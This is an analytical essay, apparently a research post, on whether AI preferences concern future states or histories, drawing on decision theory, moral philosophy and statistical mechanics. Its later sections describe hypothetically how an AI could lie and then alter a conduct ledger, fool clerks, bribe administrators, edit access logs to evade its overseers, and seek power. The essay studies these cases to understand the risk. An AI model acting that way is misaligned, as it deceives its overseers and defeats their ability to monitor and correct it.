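The book example also shows that Ngo's distinction doesn't separate dangerous goals from safe ones. An AI that wanted the book to have a thousand years of readers would have reason to secure printing presses, money and its own survival. Ngo nevertheless classes this goal, like "never lie", as a preference over trajectories. Byrnes classes it, like the paperclip goal, as a preference about future states, because he lets such a preference cover many later dates. A modeller could even turn it into a preference over single states by adding to each state a count of the years in which someone read the book.

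A commenter in a later discussion of decision theory said that an argument like the traveller's needs preferences that are circular for a single occasion. Someone who likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends might pay a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. They get what they want each time, even though the swaps look circular. Now suppose that for next Monday alone they prefer yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They trade a ticket for a red shirt for a yellow ticket, trade that for a green one, and then pay a dollar to get the red one back, so they end up with their original ticket and a dollar less.

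The outcomes in this example are large sets of histories, such as all those in which the person wears red next Monday and has $1,000. The argument works as long as the trades themselves don't affect how the person ranks these sets. So the argument depends on how coarse the outcomes are, not on whether they are states or histories.

### Grouping histories by what anything cares about

In reply to Ngo, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to these debates, proposed a way to choose the coarseness. As he understood Yudkowsky's argument, some optimization process, such as evolution, a training run or a team of engineers, produces each capable agent and will tend to detect and correct behaviour that is a clear loss by the process's own standards. Dai concluded that the relevant outcomes should be whatever might matter to such processes. Formally, he put two possible trajectories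 in the same group if and only if no optimization process in our light cone (the region of space and time that light signals can connect with us) is likely to distinguish between them in any way.

The twitching robot no longer counts as wanting R. No agent is likely to care whether the robot follows R or some other random pattern, so all 1,024 patterns fall into the same group and have the same utility, other things being equal. If the robot paid a dollar to switch from another pattern to R, an observer could call that a waste.

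But Dai's grouping doesn't make the robot incoherent. Its pointless twitching is still optimal for any utility function that ranks twitching at least as high as everything else the robot could do, including a function that ranks everything equally. So Dai's repair, like preferences over states, needs a limit on indifference. A commenter on Ngo's post noted that a reward function drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of having more than one best trajectory. This makes ruling out ties less of a judgement call than Ngo had suggested.

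Shah's essay had already answered this kind of repair. He agreed that nobody would build an AI to follow a random pattern, but pointed out that this is an empirical fact about humans, or about whatever else builds agents. Ngo endorsed the reply and added that coherence arguments add little once we have such facts about likely goals. Dai answered that "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" still has a reasonable interpretation that avoids Ngo's and Shah's criticism. Both sides seem right. Dai's version makes a prediction, but one that depends on what kinds of optimizers exist. Yudkowsky's own premise was also a forecast, to which he gave a 75 percent probability, that an AI capable enough to matter for human survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure.

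Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She describes a goal-directed AI as one that consistently does whatever makes "certain favored outcomes" more likely. This description also requires a set of outcomes, and Dai's set is one candidate.

Dai's groups depend on facts about the world, so they are less arbitrary than a free choice by the modeller. They can still change for odd reasons. If a hobbyist somewhere starts rewarding robots for following R, then R gets its own group, and every robot that happens to follow R could count as wanting to follow R. The groups may also lack clear boundaries. Perhaps nothing is likely to care about a difference of a thousandth of a degree in room temperature, but 20,000 such steps lead from 20°C to 40°C, a difference that plenty of people care about. Somebody would have to decide where to draw the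 boundaries.

Dai's groups also don't separate the paperclip system from the honest one. People care whether AIs lie, so histories with lies and histories without them belong to different groups. "Never lie" is therefore a preference over his outcomes just as much as "many paperclips in 2050" is. His proposal excludes pointless preferences, regardless of what time they concern.

Another suggestion is to judge models by how simply they explain behaviour. In one exchange, a researcher proposed that capable agents will usually act in ways that follow from simple utility functions, while other behaviour is easier to explain by a simple policy. For example, "never lie" is easy to state as a policy but awkward to express as a utility function. The other participant took this as a point against utility functions, since many people live partly by such rules. A modeller who has to predict what an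 AI does next can't choose just any set of outcomes.

### When two outcomes must count as different

Philosophers had a similar dispute about rationality much earlier. Humeans, following David Hume, hold that no preference is irrational by itself. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) argues that this moderate position is untenable.

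His example, as Mamou retells it, is Maurice, who would rather stay home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. That is a circle. Maurice replies that there are two ways to stay home. Staying home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward, and staying home when he could have gone to Rome does not. With four outcomes his ranking is consistent:

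home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

The reply sounds reasonable, but anyone with circular preferences can make a similar one. If every such distinction is allowed, transitivity rules out nothing.

Broome considered two remedies. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second is to allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about them makes a preference rational. A Humean cannot accept either remedy, because both imply that some individual preferences are irrational.

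Either remedy would limit the modeller's freedom, provided there are facts about which preferences are rational. It is rational to care whether you lied, so honest and dishonest histories would be different outcomes. But if nothing makes it rational to prefer a trillion useless paperclips to a billion, the first remedy has the strange result that the two are a single outcome, so the theory can't represent what the paperclip system wants. The second remedy treats them as different outcomes and classifies the system as irrational, but that wouldn't make it any safer. Both remedies rely on a standard for what agents ought to prefer, which is a poor guide to what an AI does prefer.

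The philosopher James Dreier thought Maurice could be rational if he really cares about the comparison. Dreier would test this by asking him to rank "home instead of Rome" against mountaineering, a choice he can never face. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, but nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test. Mamou answers instead that decision theory takes a list of outcomes as given. Maurice may use the list of three or the list of four, but he cannot claim that both include exactly what matters to him.

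That is a real limit on the modeller's freedom, and a formula that Mamou takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes it more exact. The desirability of a coarse description p is the average over the finer cases pᵢ that it covers, weighted by how likely each is if p is true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose an agent cares only about answering the first of the three questions truthfully, and assigns 1 to doing so and 0 to anything else. Ana's record "1 lie" covers TTL, TLT and LTT. If these are equally likely, its desirability is 2/3, but under a plan to lie first and then tell the truth, it is 0. "1 lie" therefore has no fixed value for this agent, because Ana's records leave out something it cares about. For an agent committed to never lying, "1 lie" is worth 0 under every plan. Ana can choose which records to keep, but not whether they are adequate for a particular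 agent. The auditors' dispute remains, because Ana's records are adequate for the second agent and Ben's for the first, and the formula doesn't single out either set as *the* description of the final state.

### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers use the same technique on whole theories of right and wrong, and call it *consequentializing*. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) takes whatever is relevant under a theory to whether an act is right, and treats it as relevant to how good the act's outcome is. In the example that opens Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), an absolute ban on lying becomes the rule that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies, which redescribes the honest system as a maximizer.

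The recipe depends on a broad notion of outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, utilitarians tended to count only what an act causes later, but it is now standard to count everything that would be the case if someone performed the act, including the act itself. The dispute between Byrnes and his critics over "consequentialism" depended on much the same choice. The AI category requires the narrow notion, because the broad one counts the lie itself as part of the outcome.

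Dreier thinks that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in different notation, just as 100°C and 212°F are the same temperature. If so, calling a theory consequentialist gives no information about it. But one of the encyclopedia's examples suggests that two views can agree about every act and still differ. Some believers hold that right acts are those God wills, and that God wills the greatest total pleasure. They agree with utilitarians until they become convinced that God wills something else. Similarly, an AI that avoids lying because its developers forbid it may behave just like one that ranks its own lies as the worst outcome, until the developers permit a lie. A modeller who treated the two as equivalent would then make a wrong prediction.

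The recipe also has limits, at least if the result has to be a single ranking. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines consequentialism as the claim that right acts are exactly those that maximize one complete ranking of possible worlds. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Which worlds it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
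- Every situation offers at least one right choice.
- If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

A theory that counts "good enough" acts as right can fail the last condition. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent of the well-being that the best option would. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cutoff falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, even though the one worth 100 is still available. No single ranking of worlds gives both results, so an AI that followed this rule would not be maximizing any ranking. Engineers could discover this by varying its options.

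That discovery depends on coarse-graining too, because it treats "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when 60 was available" as the same outcome. Maurice would separate them. Brown considers this response and rejects it. If each outcome includes the options that were available, the agent never chooses between outcomes from different menus, so many different rankings fit its behaviour equally well and there is no single thing that it maximizes.

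The condition about who is choosing separates the honest system from the paperclip system. Suppose either you or I must lie. "I never lie" requires me to choose the world where you lie, and requires you to choose the world where I do, so no shared ranking of worlds fits us both. All copies of a paperclip system could share one. This difference doesn't depend on whether outcomes are states or histories, and it may explain why an AI would pass on a goal about paperclips to its successors more readily than a personal rule. But the condition doesn't identify the dangerous systems, because "I should own everything in 2050" also fails it, and an AI with that goal would have every reason to gather power.

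## The view that macrostates are relative to observers or to their abilities

Even if decision theory lets a modeller use any set of outcomes, the right set might still depend on facts such as what an observer can tell apart or what an agent can do. Physicists have argued about this since the 1870s because entropy, a central quantity in the theory of heat, depends on how someone groups microstates into macrostates. The entropy of a macrostate is a constant, k, times the logarithm of the number of microstates in it.

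A single shuffle can lower the number of red cards in the top half of the deck from twenty-six to thirteen by making the colours alternate, starting with red. About 100 trillion times as many orders have thirteen reds there as have twenty-six, so for someone who records only that number, the entropy has risen. Exactly as many orders alternate in this way as have every red card on top, so for someone who also records whether the order has this pattern, the entropy hasn't changed, and neither person is mistaken about the cards.

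### Order and the observer

James Clerk Maxwell, who helped to found the molecular theory of gases, wrote in 1878 that confusion, like order, is "not a property of material things in themselves" and exists only in relation to a mind that perceives them (quoted in Myrvold 2011, *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*). Heat and work, for example, both consist of molecular motion. When a piston does work, its molecules move together and people can direct their energy, whereas the molecules of a hot gas move in all directions and mostly escape our control.

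Maxwell compared heat to a neatly written notebook. The notebook doesn't look confused to its owner, who understands it, or to someone who cannot read, but it does to other readers. Similarly, the idea of wasted energy would not occur to a being that could follow every molecule and seize it at the right moment, or to one that could make no use of energy. It would occur only to a being in between, such as a human.

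The physicist Edwin Jaynes defended a similar view for decades. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), he calls entropy "anthropomorphic" and gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. Experimenters can describe the crystal by its temperature, pressure and volume, or by its temperature, strain and electric polarization. The two descriptions give different entropy functions for the same crystal, so Jaynes considers it meaningless to ask what its entropy is before choosing the variables. He didn't think including all the variables would avoid the choice, because a physical system always has more of them than anyone observes or controls.

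### Two kinds of argon

In his clearest example, from *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element not yet discovered. Half a mole of A1 is on one side of a partition and half a mole of A2 is on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, the gases mix until each fills the whole container.

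Someone who thinks that all argon is the same would describe the gas in the same way before and after. They could restore the original macrostate by putting the partition back, so for them the entropy change is zero. For someone who can separate the two kinds, every atom now has twice as much room as before, so the number of microstates has doubled once for each atom. With one mole of atoms in total, the entropy change is

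ΔS = R ln 2 ≈ 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 5.8 joules per kelvin,

where R is the gas constant, which is k times the number of atoms in a mole.

The difference affects how much work can be extracted. Suppose a Whifnium piston replaces the partition. A2 passes through it but A1 cannot, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands. If heat from the surroundings keeps the gas at 300 K, the piston does about 860 joules of work. A piston made of "Whafnium", which lets A1 through and stops A2, provides another 860 joules. The total, T × ΔS, is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight 176 metres. Someone who just removes the partition gets no work.

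Suppose that an onlooker who has never heard of the two kinds of argon watches the pistons. To the onlooker, the argon seems to end up exactly as it started, yet heat from the surroundings has turned entirely into work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. The owner of the pistons sees no violation, because the entropy of the gas has risen by as much as the entropy of the surroundings has fallen. But somebody who knew that A2 was itself a mixture of two gases could produce an apparent violation for the owner in the same way. Jaynes therefore restates the second law to say that people cannot reliably reduce entropy if they manipulate only the variables they used to define the macrostate.

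Maxwell had already pointed out that chemists might one day find a way to separate two samples of gas they had thought identical, and Jaynes considered the discovery of isotopes nearly a real case of this story. The treatment still has defenders. McGlynn (2025) restates it for physics teachers, and *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) argues that mixing changes the entropy only if it loses information.

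*Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl 2023) reports that the philosopher David Albert objects to bringing ignorance into physics, asking why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee. It wouldn't, but Jaynes's view doesn't require that. In his example, the gases mix whatever anyone knows, and only the amount of work someone can get from the mixing depends on what they know. Jaynes compares this to fishing, where the number of fish you catch is an objective fact even though it depends on how much you know about fish.

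But knowledge may matter less in the argon example than Jaynes suggests. A chemist who knew all about A1 and A2 but had no superior piston would get no work from mixing them. An automatic engine with both pistons would lift the weight even if nobody understood why. In 1965, Jaynes himself had described the number of microstates in a macrostate as a measure of both the experimenter's ignorance and the experimenter's degree of control. One can change without the other. *Mixing indistinguishable systems leads to a quantum Gibbs paradox* (2020) shows that an observer who cannot directly distinguish two quantum gases can still extract work by mixing them.

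### An arrow of time that depends on who is looking

The physicist Carlo Rovelli has extended the relativity of macrostates to the direction of time. Milk mixes into coffee and never separates again. The usual explanation is that the universe began in a very unusual microstate, with low entropy. Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, suggests instead that the microstate may have been ordinary, and that entropy was low in the past only relative to the few variables through which we interact with the world. He compares this to the daily rotation of the sky, which we see because we live on a spinning planet.

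His example is a box of 100 moving balls. Suppose 50 of them are in the right half at noon, and call these yellow. By one o'clock they have spread out, with about 25 on each side, so entropy has risen for anyone who tracks only the average position of the yellow balls. Now label as red the balls that are in the left half at one o'clock. These were scattered through the box at noon, so entropy has fallen for anyone who tracks only the red balls. That observer would regard one o'clock as the past and noon as the future, although the balls' motion was ordinary.

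Rovelli then replaces the observers with physical objects. He adds a very light ball for every possible subset of the heavy ones, and only the heavy balls in that subset attract it. One of the light balls therefore responds only to the average position of the yellow balls, whatever anybody knows or believes. Rovelli insists that what he knows about the molecules in a cup of tea is not what makes it cool. The coarse-graining is instead relative to a physical connection. For example, the same box of air has one entropy function if it pushes on a single piston, and another if it pushes on two pistons with filters for oxygen and nitrogen.

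Albert objected that nature has only a few fundamental forces, so real interactions aren't as arbitrary as those of the light balls. Rovelli replied that a few forces allow countless kinds of interaction. Human eyes, for instance, pick out just three variables from an endless variety of light waves. The example shows that real systems are selective, but an eye adds up light over broad ranges of wavelength, which is very different from responding to fifty particular balls. Rovelli offers the general idea as a conjecture and calls it "speculative but intriguing" in *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021).

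Even as a conjecture, this view makes strange groupings harder to dismiss. For a system with the right physical connections, sorting the microstates of 2050 by whether anyone lied in 2030 would be the obvious way to describe the world, though it looks as contrived as tracking the yellow balls. Whether a particular AI is such a system depends on its sensors and on what it can move.

### From minds to means

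Myrvold draws a more modest conclusion from Maxwell. He calls a concept *means-relative* if it depends on an agent's means of gathering information about a system or manipulating it. Agents differ in their means, but he thinks calling such concepts subjective would be misleading, because whether someone has a Whifnium piston is a physical fact. If people kept finding new ways to separate gases, they would keep revising their estimates of entropy, perhaps without ever reaching a final answer. In *The Science of ΘΔcs*, Myrvold (2020) defends a science of manipulations on this basis, in which the agents need not be human.

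Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, gives a formal version. He had argued in *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014) that thermodynamics is about which changes someone can bring about with a fixed list of operations. In the later paper, a coarse-graining represents an agent's degree of control, and finer coarse-grainings go with more powerful agents. It has to fit what the agent can do. If J is the rule that discards detail, C is an operation and s is the exact state, the simplest form of the condition is

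J(C(J(s))) = J(C(s)).

In other words, someone who discards the detail before the operation gets the same coarse result as someone who keeps it until afterwards.

If an agent can turn over the first card, this rules out Ana's records of the three cards but not Ben's. When the agent turns the card over, a record of Ben's that was "first true, even" becomes "first a lie, odd", and his other records change just as predictably. But if Ana's record was "1 lie", there may now be either no cards face down or two, depending on which card it was, and Ana didn't write that down.

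The condition doesn't single out one coarse-graining, however. The exact description always satisfies it, and so does a description that puts every arrangement of the cards into one group. (Robertson has separately defended coarse-grainings that yield an autonomous macro-description, which is one whose future can be predicted from its own variables.)

Quantum physicists take a similar approach in resource theories. They specify which states are available and which operations an experimenter can perform, and they count any state the experimenter cannot make this way as a resource. For some natural choices of states and operations, they can derive a quantum version of the second law.

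#### Relative but objective

Robertson and Prunkl argue that all these approaches leave thermodynamics objective. They compare the approaches to special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about how much time passes between two events. Once somebody specifies a reference frame, everyone agrees how much time passes in it. Similarly, the owner of the pistons and the puzzled onlooker can agree that mixing the argon raises entropy by R ln 2 relative to the owner's resources and by zero relative to the onlooker's. Robertson and Prunkl conclude that relative quantities may be less fundamental than absolute ones without being less objective.

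The comparison is imperfect because in relativity no frame provides more information than another, and physicists can convert measurements in either direction. The owner of the pistons can work out the onlooker's description by ignoring the difference between A1 and A2, but the onlooker can't work out the owner's description because they never recorded that difference. Still, this inequality is an objective fact about the two people and their equipment.

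The limits of what better means could achieve are less clear. Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that guards a small door between two vessels of air. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so that one vessel heats up and the other cools without any work. Maxwell thought that only clumsiness kept people from doing this. Many physicists now think that Landauer's principle rules it out. According to this principle, resetting one bit of memory raises entropy by at least k ln 2, so the demon would undo its reduction in entropy when it cleared its memory.

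Philosophers dispute the proofs of the principle, and Myrvold thinks that on Maxwell's view it is a tautology, which can't show what is physically possible. Robertson and Prunkl point out that people can now manipulate individual molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed. Wallace divides the second law into two claims. The first, that entropy never decreases, holds only relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can violate it. The second is that no engine can run in a cycle that does nothing except turn heat into work, and even an agent with complete control over microstates could not violate it. An agent's abilities may therefore determine how it should group states without determining everything it can achieve.

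### The history ledger

Byrnes applies the same idea to AI with the example of a history ledger. If an AI cares what a record of its conduct will contain in 2050 and can alter that record, its preference is about a future state. If nobody can breach the ledger, Byrnes thinks we should say the preference isn't really about the distant future. He sees such a ledger as a way to build an AI with preferences about trajectories.

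The three cards can serve as a small ledger. This time, the agent can tamper with them after it has answered all three questions. Suppose it wants either to leave no card face down or just to leave the first card face up. What it has to do when answering depends on what it can do afterwards:

| What the agent can do to the cards | To leave no card face down, it must | To leave the first card face up, it must |
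|---|---|---|
| Nothing | never lie | answer the first question truthfully |
| Swap any two cards | never lie | tell the truth at least once |
| Turn over the second and third cards together | tell the truth first, then either lie twice or not at all | answer the first question truthfully |
| Turn over any card | do nothing in particular | do nothing in particular |

If the agent cannot touch the cards, both goals work like preferences about its conduct. If it can turn over any card, it can lie three times and still get what it wants. With the abilities in the middle rows, only one of the goals still requires the corresponding honest conduct.

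These abilities also give us a reason to prefer one auditor's records to the other's. Swapping cards never changes how many are face down, so Ana's records remain good evidence of what the swapping agent said. Turning over the second and third cards together never changes the first card or whether the number of face-down cards is even or odd, so Ben's records remain good evidence of what the card-turning agent said. We can't tell which auditor has the better description just by looking at the table; we also need to know what the agent can do to it.

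The exact microstate of the world is an extreme case because, if the laws of physics are reversible, no one can falsify its record of the past. Any tampering leaves its own traces somewhere in the microstate. By Byrnes's rule, a preference for final microstates with no lie in their past is therefore a preference about trajectories, however capable the AI is. This answers the rewriting argument without claiming that some groupings of microstates are more natural than others.

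Ordinary ledgers have no such protection. If Landauer's principle is correct, the minimum energy needed to erase a gigabyte at room temperature is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. Passwords, guards and backup copies keep ledgers safe, and a capable AI might get past all of these. The entries also have to be accurate when they are written. An AI that can fool the clerk who writes them doesn't need to alter them later, so a preference for a clean ledger could amount to a preference for not getting caught.

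### Preferences that change category

The same preference can therefore move from one category to the other as an AI becomes more capable. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to a clean ledger in 2050 and 0 to any other ledger, and can gain another 0.05 by telling a particular lie. If it tells the truth, it gets 1. If it lies and has a probability p of cleaning the ledger afterwards, it can expect p + 0.05, so lying is better when p is above 0.95. With the same values, the AI tells the truth at p = 0.9, where lying is worth 0.95, and lies at p = 0.99, where lying is worth 1.04.

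Engineers who tested only the weaker version might conclude that it valued honesty. They could find out more by giving it a ledger it could easily alter. An AI that wanted never to lie would remain honest, because no amount of skill lets anyone change what they have already said. But this test works only if the AI believes the ledger is the real one.

The paperclip goal also depends on what the AI can do. If an AI can only bend wire, its goal works much like a preference for bending wire. Power becomes worth seeking only once the AI can also trade, hire people or break into computers, because it then has many ways to get paperclips.

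We would have to classify an AI by what it could do by 2050, not just by its present abilities. At p = 0.9, the AI with the ledger already has a reason to acquire passwords and take control of the backups, because it would get 1.05 instead of 1 if it were certain to be able to clean the ledger. But what it could do by 2050 depends partly on how much power it gathers in the meantime, which the classification was supposed to help us predict. We could avoid this circularity by asking what abilities the AI would acquire *if it tried*. By that standard, though, an AI that could become very capable could alter most real ledgers.

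### Whose abilities count

Suppose that an AI can alter the ledger but its overseers cannot. If we go by the overseers' abilities, the AI's preference is about its conduct, and they have little to worry about. If we go by the AI's abilities, the preference is about a future state, and the AI may have a reason to lie. The AI's abilities are the better guide here, because the AI decides whether to lie.

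Whether the overseers would find out depends partly on their abilities. If the AI can edit both the ledger and the log of who has opened it, an honest history and a dishonest one may lead to the same macrostate as far as the overseers can tell. They would be like Jaynes's onlooker, who didn't know that there were two kinds of argon. Better equipment might let them distinguish the two histories, for example by examining the disks for traces of deleted files. This would also make it harder for the AI to leave a record that looked honest, so the AI's abilities depend partly on the overseers' abilities.

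It can also be hard to say which abilities belong to the AI. If the AI can bribe or persuade an administrator who can edit the ledger, it can get the ledger edited. The administrator might count as one of the AI's means or as another agent in its way. Which of these applies may depend on the frame, the set of prior choices relative to which something counts as an agent.

Myrvold's means are physical, which suits questions about how much work someone could get from a gas. But an AI acts on what it thinks it can do, so to predict its behavior we need to know its beliefs about its abilities as well as the abilities themselves. It may stay honest for decades with the password within reach if it wrongly believes that nobody can alter the ledger, or lie and get caught if it wrongly believes that it has the password.

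A classification can be relative to an agent's abilities without being arbitrary. Any auditor can check that this preference is about a future state for an AI that has the password and about conduct for an AI that doesn't, and this would be true even if no auditor existed. An auditor who used a human clerk's abilities instead would reach a different answer because they would be answering a different question. The auditors would still have to agree on how likely tampering must be to succeed, and over what period, before a ledger counts as alterable. They would also have to check again whenever the AI got a new tool.

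## The view that the dynamics single out the right macrostates

Some physicists and philosophers think the laws of motion provide a steadier basis for grouping states than an agent's changing abilities. There are astronomically many ways to group the microstates of a gas, and almost all of them are useless because knowing only the gas's current group isn't enough to predict its next one. A few groupings, such as those by temperature, pressure and volume, do allow such predictions. On this view, the laws of motion, rather than anyone's choice, determine which groupings these are.

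The shuffled deck has macro-descriptions of both kinds. Suppose someone writes down only the colour of the card in each position. The shuffle always sends a card in a given position to the same new position, so the current colours determine the colours after the next shuffle. This macro-description is therefore autonomous, though very detailed. The number of reds in the top half is not autonomous, because if there are thirteen now, there can be anywhere from 0 to 26 after the next shuffle, depending on where in each half the reds are.

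### The Zwanzig–Zeh–Wallace construction

The philosopher of physics Katie Robertson has worked out this view in most detail. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, defends a method that Robert Zwanzig introduced and that Dieter Zeh and David Wallace developed. It starts from the reversible laws for particles and ends with equations for one-way processes such as diffusion and radioactive decay. There are three stages:

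1. Replace the single microstate with a probability density ρ, which covers all the microstates the system might be in. The reversible laws then describe how ρ changes.
2. Choose a rule P that splits ρ into a relevant part, ρᵣ = Pρ, and an irrelevant part, ρᵢ = ρ − ρᵣ. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs divided the space of microstates into small boxes and kept only the average density in each box. Other rules discard the correlations between particles, or quantum interference.
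3. Find an equation for ρᵣ that mentions neither ρᵢ nor the past.

The third stage is the hard one. Rearranging the reversible laws gives an exact equation of the form

dρᵣ/dt = F ρᵢ(t₀) + ∫ G(s) ρᵣ(t − s) ds,

where the integral covers the time since the start, t₀. The first term is the influence of whatever detail P discarded at the start. The second makes the present rate of change depend on what ρᵣ used to be, so the system has a kind of memory. Nothing has become irreversible yet. Two assumptions then remove both complications. The first is that ρᵢ is zero at the start. The second is that G dies away so fast that ρᵣ hardly changes in the meantime. What remains is

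dρᵣ/dt ≈ D ρᵣ,

which is autonomous and runs one way. The entropy of ρᵣ never falls under this equation, although the entropy of the full density ρ stays constant.

Gibbs compared the density to a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink stretches into finer and finer threads without changing its volume, but from a distance the water comes to look evenly blue.

Any choice of P leads to the exact equation, because any part of ρ can count as "relevant", but only a few choices satisfy the two assumptions and lead to the autonomous equation.

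### Forgetting at every step, or once at the end

Solving the autonomous equation amounts to repeatedly letting the density evolve for a moment and then discarding the irrelevant part. The real evolution of the particles involves no such discarding, so the method gives the right answer only if it leads to the same ρᵣ as letting the exact laws run and discarding the irrelevant part once, at the end. Robertson follows Wallace in calling a density that meets this condition "forwards compatible" with P. Wallace uses a similar condition for an agent's operations, with the operation in place of the passage of time.

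The deck shows how it can hold and then fail. Suppose all the red cards start on top, and we predict the number of reds in the top half in two ways. The first way is to forget everything except that number after each shuffle and treat all orders with the same number as equally likely. The second is to keep track of the exact order and count the reds only when we need a prediction.

| Shuffles | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
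|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting every time (average) | 26 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Forgetting once, at the end | 26 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 26 |

For seven shuffles the two methods agree to within one card. On the eighth, the deck returns to its starting order and the first method is off by thirteen cards. Henri Poincaré proved that isolated gases also eventually return close to their starting states, so no density stays forwards compatible forever. But a gas takes so long to return that this hardly matters.

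After seven shuffles, the deck looks thoroughly mixed to someone who counts reds, but its order ensures that all of them will come to the top. Similarly, in the spin-echo experiment, atomic spins in a magnetic field drift out of step, and then a radio pulse makes them line up again and emit a signal. Anyone who had discarded the correlations between the spins would not have predicted the signal. Some critics reject coarse-graining altogether because of this experiment. Robertson replies that the condition plainly fails here, so nobody should expect the method to work. Her only explanation for why such cases are the exception is that "nature is kind".

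*Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (te Vrugt, 2021) partly fills a gap in that answer. (Mori-Zwanzig is physicists' usual name for the method.) The paper shows mathematically that forwards compatibility requires both a simple starting density and a memory that fades quickly. Whether a grouping works is therefore a fact about the world, but only about a particular system, starting condition and stretch of time.

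### Is the asymmetry illusory or anthropocentric?

Critics have called coarse-graining "deceitful", and Robertson sorts their complaints into two. The first is that the one-way behaviour is an illusion that physicists create by repeatedly throwing information away. The second is that it is anthropocentric, because no law of physics sets the size of Gibbs's boxes.

She traces both complaints to a bad defence of coarse-graining, which is that our instruments are too imprecise to detect the discarded detail. This imprecision isn't enough to justify a grouping, because the variables we can observe sometimes have no autonomous dynamics. It is also unnecessary, because physicists derive these equations without considering the resolution of their instruments, and better instruments are unlikely to change the equations.

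Robertson defends coarse-graining on the grounds that it leaves things out without saying anything false. A frictionless plane misdescribes real planes, and physicists would put the friction back if they could, whereas if they put ρᵢ back they would lose the equation for ρᵣ. But leaving things out without saying anything false isn't enough to justify a particular choice of P. We could replace the positions of everyone in Cambridge with their centre of mass, which would be a true description of the population, but a useless one if we could only find out where it goes next by following every individual and averaging again. Choosing one P over another is justified when we can predict its variables without tracking the details it leaves out.

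She illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find out where a glider will be in forty steps, you can apply the rule to every cell forty times and then look for the glider, or you can move it ten cells along the diagonal. Both methods give the same answer. The cells themselves don't move, so motion exists only in the description in terms of gliders.

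The last row of the table of shuffles answers the charge of illusion. Nobody forgets anything along the way in that row, yet the number of reds still drops from 26 to about 13 and stays there for seven shuffles. Likewise, if forwards compatibility holds, the entropy of ρᵣ rises even when physicists coarse-grain only once. Robertson admits that she assumes the *direction* of the asymmetry rather than deriving it. The same steps applied backwards in time would predict that entropy was higher in the past, which is badly wrong. She does not try to explain why only the forward version works.

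Robertson responds to the charge of anthropocentrism in *Time, and Time Again (in Thermal Physics)* by saying that whether a coarse-graining uncovers autonomous dynamics is "a fact that has little to do with us". But she concedes that descriptions at different levels are useful for different purposes, that usefulness may depend on human interests, and that Cambridge's centre of mass may follow some law we aren't clever enough to spot. Robertson thinks these points apply to all of science and so don't count against coarse-graining in particular. That is a good defence of statistical mechanics, but showing that coarse-graining is no worse off than the rest of science isn't enough to settle which states an AI's preferences are about.

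### Starting from a question

Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore give a procedure for constructing macrostates in a paper that circulated from 2003 and reached a journal in 2024. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, begin with whatever an observer can measure and wants to predict. They then put two histories of measurements into the same state if and only if both give the same probabilities for everything the observer might measure later:

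Pr(future | history 1) = Pr(future | history 2).

Sometimes this procedure adds variables. The position of an object coasting through space doesn't predict its next position, but its position and velocity together do. Sometimes it removes them. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals have no front or back, so an instrument that reports which way they point records a distinction that makes no difference. The result, they show, is the coarsest grouping that predicts the chosen measurements as well as the entire history could. (Predicting itself is not enough to make a grouping good. Someone who puts every microstate into a single group will always predict the next group correctly and will never learn anything.)

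Suppose that after the agent has answered, a machine moves the first of Ana and Ben's three cards to the end of the row every night. Ana wants to predict how many cards are face down. That number never changes, so her four records are already good macrostates. Ben wants to predict whether the first card is face down and whether the number of face-down cards is even. Tomorrow's first card is today's second card, which he didn't record. By the second night he has seen two of the cards and can infer the third from whether the number is even, and from then on he can predict both things. His macrostates are therefore all eight exact arrangements.

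Although Ana and Ben applied the same procedure to the same cards under the same dynamics, Ana can still express only 16 of the 256 sortings, while Ben can now express all of them. If the machine breaks down and the cards stay where they are, each auditor can perfectly predict their later records from their original ones, and their dispute is unchanged.

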